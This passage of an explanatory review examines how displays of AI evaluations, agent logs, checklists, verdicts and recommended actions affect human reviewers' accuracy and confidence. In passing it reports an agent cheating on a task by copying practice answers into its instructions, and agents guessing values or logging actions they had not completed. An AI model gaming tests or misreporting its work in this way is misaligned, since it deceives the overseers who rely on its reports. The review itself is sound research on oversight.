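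Rankings have a similar problem. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving each model a range of plausible ranks, such as second to fifth. The range would show readers that a small lead may not mean much, provided they know how to read it. *AILuminate* (2025), written by the developers of a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists scores shown without uncertainty and users who don't understand the display as possible failures. Its remedy is to test the display with its intended users and revise it.

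Even experts can find leaderboards unfamiliar. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of whom had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards. One didn't know what the benchmark columns meant at first. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven of the eight relied mainly on other people's recommendations when choosing a model. Eight interviews are too few to show how common such confusion is.

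*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to the Systemic Risk Index. Its report cards assign no letter grades. A summary for non-specialists explains what each benchmark measures, gives its main caveat and describes its intended use. If technical settings are missing, the card carries a plain-language warning that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

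Such warnings would appear often. In a collection of about 102,000 published results, 96.5 percent of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Better design can't supply unpublished information, but it can keep a bare number from looking complete. The 12 people the team interviewed were generally positive about the cards, and one praised the time they saved. The team has not yet tested systematically how well people can use the cards, but plans to.

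*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes a simpler format, an "AI nutrition label" that summarises how a model affects people and links to the underlying evidence. Research on privacy policies suggests the benefit could be small. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026), people answered an estimated 78.1 percent of comprehension questions correctly with a nutrition label, 75.6 percent with a label that linked to the full policy, and 75.5 percent with a scrolling version that told the policy as a story. AI scores may be harder to summarise than privacy policies, but the study shows that researchers can measure whether a format helps.

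### What would settle the question

A convincing study would recruit the people a dashboard is meant for and randomly assign them to different versions of it. One group might see only averages with letter grades, another the average and worst case side by side, and a third the same scores with a plain statement of what they don't show. Everyone would answer the same questions, including some whose correct answer is "cannot tell". The same method would work for other displayed numbers, such as the confidence values in reports of an agent's failures.

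The study would have to be much larger than a survey of 21 people. If half of one group and 60 percent of another answered a question correctly, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Asking each person several questions could reduce that number.

Participants should also make a decision, such as whether a model is suitable for a particular job, in cases where the researchers know the right answer. People can know what a score measures and still not know how to act on it, like the company that couldn't decide what to do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The model should be suitable in some of the cases. Otherwise, a version covered in warnings could look successful just because it made people reject every model.

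## Do lists, flowcharts and checklists help reviewers find errors?

A reviewer can understand every score on a dashboard and still miss a mistake in the work being scored, especially when an agent took dozens of steps. Designers have tried replacing the usual list of steps with diagrams, cited summaries and checklists. People generally find facts faster with these layouts than in a raw log, but there is much less evidence that they notice more wrong answers. In one experiment, reviewers missed as many errors with a carefully built checklist as with a step list, and were more confident about the ones they missed.

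### One agent run in five forms

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. One of their tasks asks how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and will visit four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

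saving = 4 × price of one day's tickets − price of the annual passes

Finding the right prices is harder. The aquarium's prices varied by day and were different for Washington residents. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and when it couldn't find the child's price, it often estimated it. Any error in a daily price is multiplied by four, so a guess that is $5 too high for the five-year-old adds $20 to the supposed saving.

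The table shows how such a run might look in five forms. The wording and scores are invented, but the guesses are ones the agent made in the first study.

| Form | What the reviewer might see | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | "Opened ticket page. Chose a date. Read adult price. Youth price not found. Estimated youth price..." | The estimate, which is one line among dozens |
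| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → find pass prices → multiply by 4 → subtract | The estimate, which happened inside the first box |
| Tree of scores | Overall 0.8, from arithmetic 1.0, sources 0.9 and completeness 0.5 | Which price is missing, and whether the scores are right |
| Cited prose | "Passes would save your family money, based on the day-ticket and membership prices," with links to screenshots | The residency assumption, because no page supports or contradicts it |
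| Checklist | Requirements: adult prices found, youth price unknown. Assumptions: not Washington residents, one day's price used for all visits | Anything that the checklist's author didn't think to include |

Length is the main reason to replace the list. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) converted 3,973 coding-agent runs into graphs. The raw records averaged about 35,700 lines, while the graphs averaged about 35 nodes and 50 arrows. The software merges repeated actions into one node, so a reviewer can see that an agent kept repeating the same steps, which is hard to notice in a list when the repeats are thousands of lines apart. Each node still links to the agent's full reasoning, action and result at that point.

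Graphs also differ in how much detail they show. *TraceView* (2026), a tool for inspecting agents that repair programs, has a compact view for scanning a run step by step and a detailed view that splits each step into a thought, an action and a result. The detailed view makes it easier to notice an action that doesn't follow from the thought before it, but it has three times as many nodes.

### NIST's tree of scores

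A tree of scores organises judgements about a system instead of the system's actions. NIST designed one called CoRIx to measure "contextual robustness", meaning how well an AI system keeps working across real-world settings and users' expectations. The score is the whole tree, in which each parent node summarises its children with an average, a chart or a piece of text. A reader can stop at the top or open any branch down to the individual answers.

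In NIST's worked example, three users answer two questions on a scale up to 4, and two annotators answer three questions on a scale up to 5. The slides combine the answers to each question and then average upwards:

users = (3/4 + 0/4) / 2 = 0.375

annotators = (4.5/5 + 0.5/5 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.533

field testing = (0.375 + 0.533) / 2 = 0.454

A reader who sees only 0.454 can't tell that the users' typical answer was 3 out of 4 on one question and zero on the other. Opening the branch also lets the reader check the sums. The two annotators answered their first question with 4 and 3, which can't produce the 4.5 on the slide. The slip is harmless in an illustrative example, but a reader couldn't have found it from the top of the tree.

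The example then combines field testing with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Field testing scores 0.454 and red teaming scores 0.838. The node above them takes the higher score, so the 0.454 is hidden until someone opens the branch. At the top, NIST replaces the single number with a chart of four dimensions, including safety and accessibility, so that a good result on one doesn't hide a bad result on another.

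A tree can guide a reviewer to a problem only if the problem has already received a bad score. If an LLM judge accepted the estimated aquarium price, all the scores above it would look fine, and the reviewer would have no reason to open that branch. NIST's slides explain how to build the tree but include no test of whether it helps people find errors.

### What reviewers missed in the step list

In the first Magentic-UI study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once while thinking aloud. The interface showed them the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants could also watch the live browser, take control of it or change the plan.

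The final answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online basket.

The figure of ten out of 12 describes the person and the agent together. It isn't a miss rate, because some participants saw a problem but couldn't fix it. In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of those participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Only two of the 12 noticed the residency assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The study also tested only one interface, so it can't show that a different layout would have prevented these mistakes.

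It does show that, given a long list, many reviewers looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price looks plausible, so it would not prompt them to check. One participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices but trusted it anyway.

The failed pizza order shows a different problem, an error in the log itself. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. They read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained only two. A summary based on that log would repeat the error in any layout, so the reviewer needs to see the basket to catch this kind of error.

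### Flowchart, citations and checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart had a node for each important action. The cited version was a short written answer with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. All three included highlighted screenshots, and the full list of steps was always available.

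Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, checked finished runs. Each design came with two wrong outputs and one correct output.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct outputs judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong outputs | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Average time on all outputs | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

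Reviewers using the checklist did best and took longest. But each design had its own tasks, so the checklist tasks may have been easier. For example, reviewers using the flowchart had to check whether at least three people with children had recommended certain hikes in Yellowstone, while those using the checklist had to find gyms near a museum in West Virginia.

The marking also differed between designs. Reviewers could answer that they had "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted this as correct for both of the wrong outputs in the cited version, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. This probably made the citations look more helpful than they were.

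The numbers are also small, as the percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers, so they overstate how long a review would normally take. The study can't show how the three designs rank, but it was useful for choosing one to test properly, which is how the team used it.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

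When reviewers accepted a wrong answer, they often cited the way the agent had worked as their reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others said the steps seemed logical or that they would have done the task similarly.

The aquarium task shows why this is a poor test. Looking up the ticket and pass prices, multiplying by four and subtracting is the right method, so a reviewer who checks the method will find nothing wrong with it. The agent made its mistake in carrying out one of the steps, and to stay short, a flowchart leaves out most of the detail about how each step was done. This may explain why reviewers did worst with the flowchart, though the difference in tasks may also explain it.

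Evidence can have the same effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Highlighted screenshots of the adult price and the pass price are real evidence, but they don't cover residency, and a reviewer who hasn't thought of residency won't notice that it's missing. Some participants also looked at only one of several screenshots attached to the same claim.

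Removing the process causes other problems. Participants went back to the full step list eight times with the checklist, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the checklist left the context "very torn apart". A checklist doesn't show the order of the steps, and cited prose can reverse it. Order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent opened the wrong museum's website at the start, nothing after that is reliable.

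Reviewers also used the process to catch real mistakes. One noticed that the agent had never read the hiking reviews to see whether the people who wrote them had children. A good flowchart makes a missing step like this visible, but it usually doesn't show that the agent carried out a step badly.

Participants seemed to recognise part of this conflict. On average, they ranked the full Magentic-UI display last of the four for overall preference, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the effort of working without seeing the process might encourage people to think harder. Reviews took longer with the checklist, which could equally be because people thought harder or because they were confused.

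Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, because it showed where the agent could have chosen differently. Several of these choices have no single right answer. In the first study, three people noticed that aquarium prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. A reviewer can't settle such choices by checking whether the agent followed its plan. An agent that stopped to ask about every choice would soon become tiresome, so listing the assumptions afterwards is a reasonable compromise.

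### The linked checklist

The third study properly compared the ordinary step list, with its screenshots, to a version that combined the list with the checklist. The team put the checklist beneath the step list and added links between the two. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

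Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged eight finished runs, four with each interface. Half of the outputs were wrong. The researchers swapped the sets of tasks between interfaces, so task difficulty was less of a problem than in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser.

The paper gives percentages and averages, from which the counts in this table follow.

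| | Step list | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist didn't help participants catch more errors. They missed 46 percent of them with both interfaces, and the rise from 73 to 77 percent came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

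The change in confidence is more worrying. People who accepted a wrong output were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one when they used the step list, but about equally sure when they used the checklist. If an organisation sent approvals to a second reviewer whenever the first had doubts, it would catch some missed errors with the step list, but the checklist seems to remove the doubts this rule depends on.

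### How certain the results are

To compare the two interfaces, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data. By their convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For confidence in wrongly accepted outputs, the calculation is roughly:

g = (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85

The 1.34 is the combined standard deviation, and the 0.96 corrects for a small sample.

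Each estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong output | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The data fit anything from a medium-sized decline in accuracy to a large improvement, so the gain of four percentage points shouldn't count as an improvement. The time saving is more plausible, but its interval also includes zero.

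Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and only barely. Even that may overstate the certainty, because the calculation treats the 11 judgements in each group as independent, although some must have come from the same people. The rise in confidence is a warning, but a larger study is needed to test it and estimate its size.

Participants had access to a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with either interface. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so both interfaces might perform worse outside the laboratory.

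### The green check marks

The researchers wrote the checklists and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, they still gave that requirement a green check mark. For example, if the agent guessed the child's ticket price but reported that it had found every price, the reviewer would see a check mark beside "prices for the whole family". That check mark looks like the result of an inspection but is based only on the agent's claim.

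Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. One participant said the agent seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark. But the new interface also added highlights, links, a summary and a list of assumptions, and any of these could have made people more confident. Testing the suggestion would require comparing the same checklist with and without the marks.

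Other tools use similar symbols. TraceView marks the last node of a run PASS, FAIL or UNSCORED, depending on the outcome of the agent's repair. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on how people treat such a result. Participants use a coding agent to build a feature that must pass a set of hidden checks. The instructions explain that the checks cover only basic functions and can't guarantee that the code meets every requirement. The researchers can then see who stops once the code passes and who goes on to read or test it.

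A working product would have to generate the checklist automatically, which could make the results better or worse. A model would probably choose some highlights less well than the researchers did. But a separate checker could test each requirement on the aquarium's website instead of copying what the agent reported. The check marks would then be more reliable, although reviewers would still have to know how often the automated checker is wrong.

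### Looking up facts and noticing mistakes

Other studies of agent displays report much larger benefits, mostly because they used a different kind of task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people test a dashboard for long-running agents. It shows each run as an activity feed, a timeline, a set of files and a terminal view. Participants used it for one run and an existing dashboard for another, and both dashboards contained the same kinds of information.

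With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds, and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. One unusually low score of 50 percent with the older dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gain. The evidence on speed is stronger, at least for questions about how the agent had spent its time. The reported p-value of 0.008 for those questions is the lowest the test can produce with eight people, so all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

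To answer the quiz questions, people had to find information in the run, such as how long something took or which files the agent produced, and the quiz included directions on where to look. That is a fair test of how well a display is organised, but reviewers looking for an unknown mistake don't have a question to guide them to it.

In one of the study's runs, for example, the agent had to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. It broke the rules of the task by copying the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. Its score was perfect on the practice questions and 0.42 on the real test. Someone could correctly report how long each stage took and which files the agent wrote without realising that it had cheated.

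*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing error detection. It describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a flow of connected actions and colours failed actions red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with an ordinary terminal log. Some questions were about where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Participants were right 95 percent of the time with VibeTrace and 76 percent with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace instead of 100.

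These are good results, but participants who are asked where the error is already know that there is one. The red marks also appear only when the computer reports a failure. In one of the team's case studies, a user opened three red nodes. In the first, a search tool had refused requests because it had received too many, but this had no lasting effect. In the other two, the agent had lacked permission to write files, so it couldn't produce the web page that the user wanted. The diagram helped him find the cause quickly.

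In the aquarium task, a price can be guessed without any command failing, so a display like this might show nothing in red. The difference between failures that the software reports and mistakes that it doesn't probably explains much of the gap between these studies' results and those for Magentic-UI.

Jyu and colleagues' study of their graph viewer is a more extreme case. Five people searched 25 runs for particular patterns, such as a command that the agent repeated at least 20 times. They found 21 of 25 with the graph and two of 25 with a command-line viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised before they used the graph. Jyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. A repeated command is obvious in a graph that merges repetitions.

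Some evaluations measured only opinions. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a diagram of a scientific agent's work 4.43 on average for interpretability, and rated raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. Users of *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a research agent with a graph of its steps, called the graph more intuitive than text, and two said it significantly increased their confidence. Given the results of the third Magentic-UI study, greater confidence is hard to count as a benefit unless accuracy also rises.

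### Graphs and text with the same errors

Direct comparisons between layouts are rare. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) summarises a review of 542 visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in AI. Tables or lists appear in 201 of them and diagrams of linked nodes in 128. The review found no evaluation for 196 techniques and a comparative evaluation for only 27.

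The largest comparison that measured error-finding, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used school mathematics problems. It gave 125 university students ten worked solutions each, nine of which contained a planted mistake. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

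| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats beat plain text by a statistically significant margin but didn't differ significantly from one another. The students' average times were similar, at about 58 seconds per solution with the graph and 65 with plain text.

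The second column is better evidence than the first. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong without reading would have scored 90 percent in the first column, above every group's average. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have improved that score. The second column measures whether students identified the wrong step, which they can't do through suspicion alone. The graph's advantage over plain text in that column was 19 percentage points.

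The graph was one of several changes. The interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour, and two of them revealed the steps one at a time. Interactive text, which had all these aids but no graph, accounted for about 13 of the 19 points. Adding such aids to a list might therefore bring much of the benefit without a diagram.

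Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time. Identical values are very unlikely for three different measures, so this is probably a copying error. Their separate comparisons of each format with plain text have different values, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the repeated statistic.

The students did well with the graph and the reviewers did poorly with Magentic-UI's flowchart, but the nodes in the two diagrams represent different things. In the mathematics graph, each node is a quantity, such as the number of tiles along a wall, and the arrows show how the solution calculates one quantity from another, so a wrong calculation is visible in the diagram. Magentic-UI's nodes are actions, such as looking up a price, so a node can look fine even when the price is wrong.

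The mathematics students also had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a reviewer of the aquarium answer has to know what the aquarium charges. Drawing the aquarium calculation as a graph of quantities might still help, because the child's ticket price would have its own node and the reviewer could ask where it came from. None of these studies tested that design on an agent's work.

### Reviewing many outputs at once

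Developers often need to compare many outputs instead of checking one. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph for this purpose against a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. The graph merges the words that replies share into common paths, which branch where the replies differ. If a model keeps giving its invented characters the same name, that name appears as one thick line.

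| Task | People in the comparison | More accurate layout | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer detailed questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 percentage points |
| Identify specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second is the least reliable because 18 of the 44 participants didn't finish with both layouts, so the comparison excludes them.

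A developer at the online shop who wants to know whether a new prompt makes the refund replies more repetitive would probably do better with the graph. To find the one reply that promises a refund after the deadline, the developer should read the list. The graph works best with short texts that have a similar structure, because long, varied outputs make it too tangled to show much beyond the fact that they vary.

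People's preferences were a poor guide to which layout to use. In all three experiments, participants said the graph helped them understand the range of outputs better, even in the two where they answered more accurately with the list. Reif and colleagues recommend combining the layouts, with the graph as an overview and the list for checking details. About 80 percent of participants viewed this combination favourably, but the experiments didn't measure how accurately people would work with it.

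## Do displayed verdicts and suggested fixes lead to better decisions?

A dashboard can show a verdict on an AI output and recommend an action, as well as arrange the evidence. Following the verdict or recommendation helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong. Researchers have measured these effects fairly well for verdicts and for recommended actions in medicine. For generated fixes, most studies count how many people accept them, which doesn't show whether the fixes were correct.

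### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

In the most detailed test of displayed verdicts, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An LLM judge rated the same sentences after splitting each into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and explaining how they bore on each claim. The team ran the judge 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating as its verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that rating, so 31 of 50 usable runs would give 0.62.

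The judge agreed with the answer key, which came from high-quality human raters, on 87.7 percent of sentences. A majority vote of ordinary participants agreed with it on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the participants did better, with 71.3 percent to the judge's 60.5. Sending only those sentences to people therefore raised the overall accuracy:

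87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

This is exception review, and it worked here although similar rules failed in Shi and colleagues' experiment. The quality of the confidence scores probably explains much of the difference. The fact-checking judge became less accurate as its confidence fell, whereas the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment were often confident about mistakes that people could have corrected. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

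They then tested what to show the people who receive the difficult cases. Ten groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of the judge's output, or none of it. The table shows how individual participants did on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| Display | Accuracy when the judge was right | Accuracy when the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
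| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Better than no help | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

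The displays with reasoning and a verdict helped most when the judge was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results with quoted evidence made people more accurate when the judge was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3 percent.

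The verdict on its own didn't cause significant overreliance, but the groups were fairly small, so this is weak evidence that showing only a verdict is harmless. The opposing arguments, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display, didn't mislead people either, perhaps because participants ignored them.

These results apply to cases where the judge was right only about 60 percent of the time. On sentences where it was more confident, some of the other displays did better than evidence alone. But in exception review, the machine handles those sentences, and people see only the cases where its verdict is least reliable. This is a good reason to leave the verdict off the reviewer's screen.

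The best display also changed as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy across all sentences was 82.7 percent, up from 75.1. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help. A company that tests its dashboard on new reviewers might choose a display that hinders them a few months later.

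The study's best accuracy, 91.3 percent, came from combining the judge with a majority vote of people who saw the evidence, compared with 89.3 percent when the people had no help. The team acknowledges that practice may have contributed to the gain, because it had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before.

### Flags and recommended actions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond differently to a warning than to a recommended action. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each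 summary described him as white or African-American and whether it identified him as Muslim.

Some participants received no AI advice, while others received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model. The team had trained it either to treat all the men alike or to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

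The table gives odds ratios. The odds of calling the police are the probability of calling divided by the probability of not calling, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the man's race or religion made no difference. For example, if participants called the police for 40 percent of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 51 percent of the African-American men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
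|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

Biased recommendations biased the decisions of both clinicians and people without clinical training, and the training gave little protection. Biased flags had no significant effect, but that alone doesn't prove that flags are safer, because the confidence intervals overlap. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the 95 percent interval is 1.06 to 2.25 with the recommendation and 0.76 to 1.65 with the flag.

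A second measure shows the difference more clearly, with intervals that do not overlap. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high (interval 1.81 to 4.40). When it only flagged a risk, the ratio was 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33).

The flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.74 with an unbiased recommendation but only 1.57 with an unbiased flag, and the unbiased flag had no statistically significant effect on non-experts. So flags seem to protect people from bad advice partly by reducing the influence of all advice. The study had no correct answers for the calls, so it can't show which kind of advice led to better decisions overall. Wording also wasn't the only difference between the recommendation and flag groups, because a recommendation appeared with every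 call and a flag only with calls the model classified as risky.

In the shop's refund case, the judge's reason, "Offers a refund after the 30-day period has ended," resembles a flag, and the proposed rewrite resembles a recommendation. A dashboard that shows both is closer to the experimental condition in which biased advice changed people's decisions. The rewrite may influence reviewers more than the advice did in the experiment, because accepting it saves them from writing a new reply, while sending medical help took no less effort than calling the police.

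But a rewrite also gives the reviewer something to check. Someone who reads "The refund period has ended" may remember that faulty goods have a longer one, while "call for police help" contains no details that could reveal a mistake. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, because none of its advice included finished work for participants to inspect.

### Recommended doses

Expertise and explanations don't seem to stop recommendations from influencing people. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases. Depending on the case, they had no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed,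 an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour, and the version with an explanation changed them by 85. Both changes were significant. Showing other doctors' doses changed prescriptions by 70, which was not significant. This doesn't show that doctors trust AI more than their colleagues, because the other doctors' doses came from real prescriptions and differed from the AI's, so the two kinds of advice shifted prescriptions by different amounts.

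Doctors gave the explanations low usefulness ratings, averaging about 2 out of 5, and these ratings didn't correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Asking reviewers whether they found a dashboard's suggestions useful therefore tells a company little about how much the suggestions affect them. Sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced the doctors' decisions but not whether it made them better or worse.

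### Mistakes that outlast the AI

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its advice. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of invented tissue samples. The AI's advice was correct for most images but always wrong for one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60.

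In the third experiment, 197 people did half the task with the AI and half without it. The table shows how often they misjudged the images that the AI always got wrong.

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| No AI first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who started with the AI made almost as many of its mistakes after it was removed as they had while using it. Those who started without it did well at first, but this practice didn't stop them from making the AI's mistakes once they saw its advice. About 81 percent of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

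The effect was weaker in the second experiment. After the AI's advice stopped, the error rate fell from 35 to 18 percent, still well above the 5 percent among people who had never had the advice. The participants were students and online volunteers who had just learned the task, so experienced reviewers might be less affected.

If the effect carries over to dashboards, it could undermine spot checks of outputs that the judge passed. Suppose the shop's judge always overlooks the longer refund period for faulty goods. Reviewers who have worked with its verdicts for months may have learned to overlook it too, and would find nothing wrong in the spot checks. Their decisions would also be unreliable for testing the judge. The shop could reduce this risk by having people who don't use the dashboard do the spot checks.

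These medical experiments are from 2022 and 2023 and used either AI systems much weaker than current ones or no real AI at all. But people still seem to follow wrong suggestions from recent models, judging by Shi and colleagues' October 2026 results.

### Failure reports at Westermo

The Swedish company Westermo makes network devices and tests them automatically every night. When a test fails, engineers have to search logs from several machines to work out why. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that collect these logs and write a report. Each report gives the most likely cause, the agent's confidence, log entries as evidence, the reasoning, next steps, assumptions and limitations. The reports combine a verdict, evidence and proposed actions, as a full dashboard does, although the software under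 test was not an AI's output.

In the study, published in September 2026, six practitioners from development, release management and project management judged reports on two real failures. They considered the log evidence one of the most valuable parts because it pointed them to relevant entries before they had decided whether to accept the diagnosis. The evidence remained useful to those who rejected the diagnosis. Participants also found the next steps helpful, partly because these showed how the agent had understood the failure. They found the reasoning section unnatural and less important, and suggested that it be hidden initially.

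The engineers also warned that a wrong diagnosis could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One said that if a report describes something as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." This fits what Vicente and Matute found, although the engineers were describing a risk and the study did not measure how often it happens.

Participants found the confidence value hard to interpret, which is understandable because nobody had calibrated it. When a calibrated system gives a confidence of 80 percent, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues got fairly well-calibrated values by counting how often repeated runs agreed. Westermo could try this too, since its simpler agent takes about 40 seconds and costs 0.75 kronor (about 7 US cents) per report. Ten reports per failure would take less than seven minutes. Westermo would still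 need to check agreement against known causes, because an agent can keep reaching the same wrong conclusion, as Jansson and colleagues note.

The study had no independently established causes for the two failures it covered, so it can't show whether the engineers were right to reject a diagnosis. It also didn't measure how long they took with and without the reports. Its support for showing evidence rests on what six people found useful, but it is consistent with the fact-checking experiment.

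### Fixes attached to review comments

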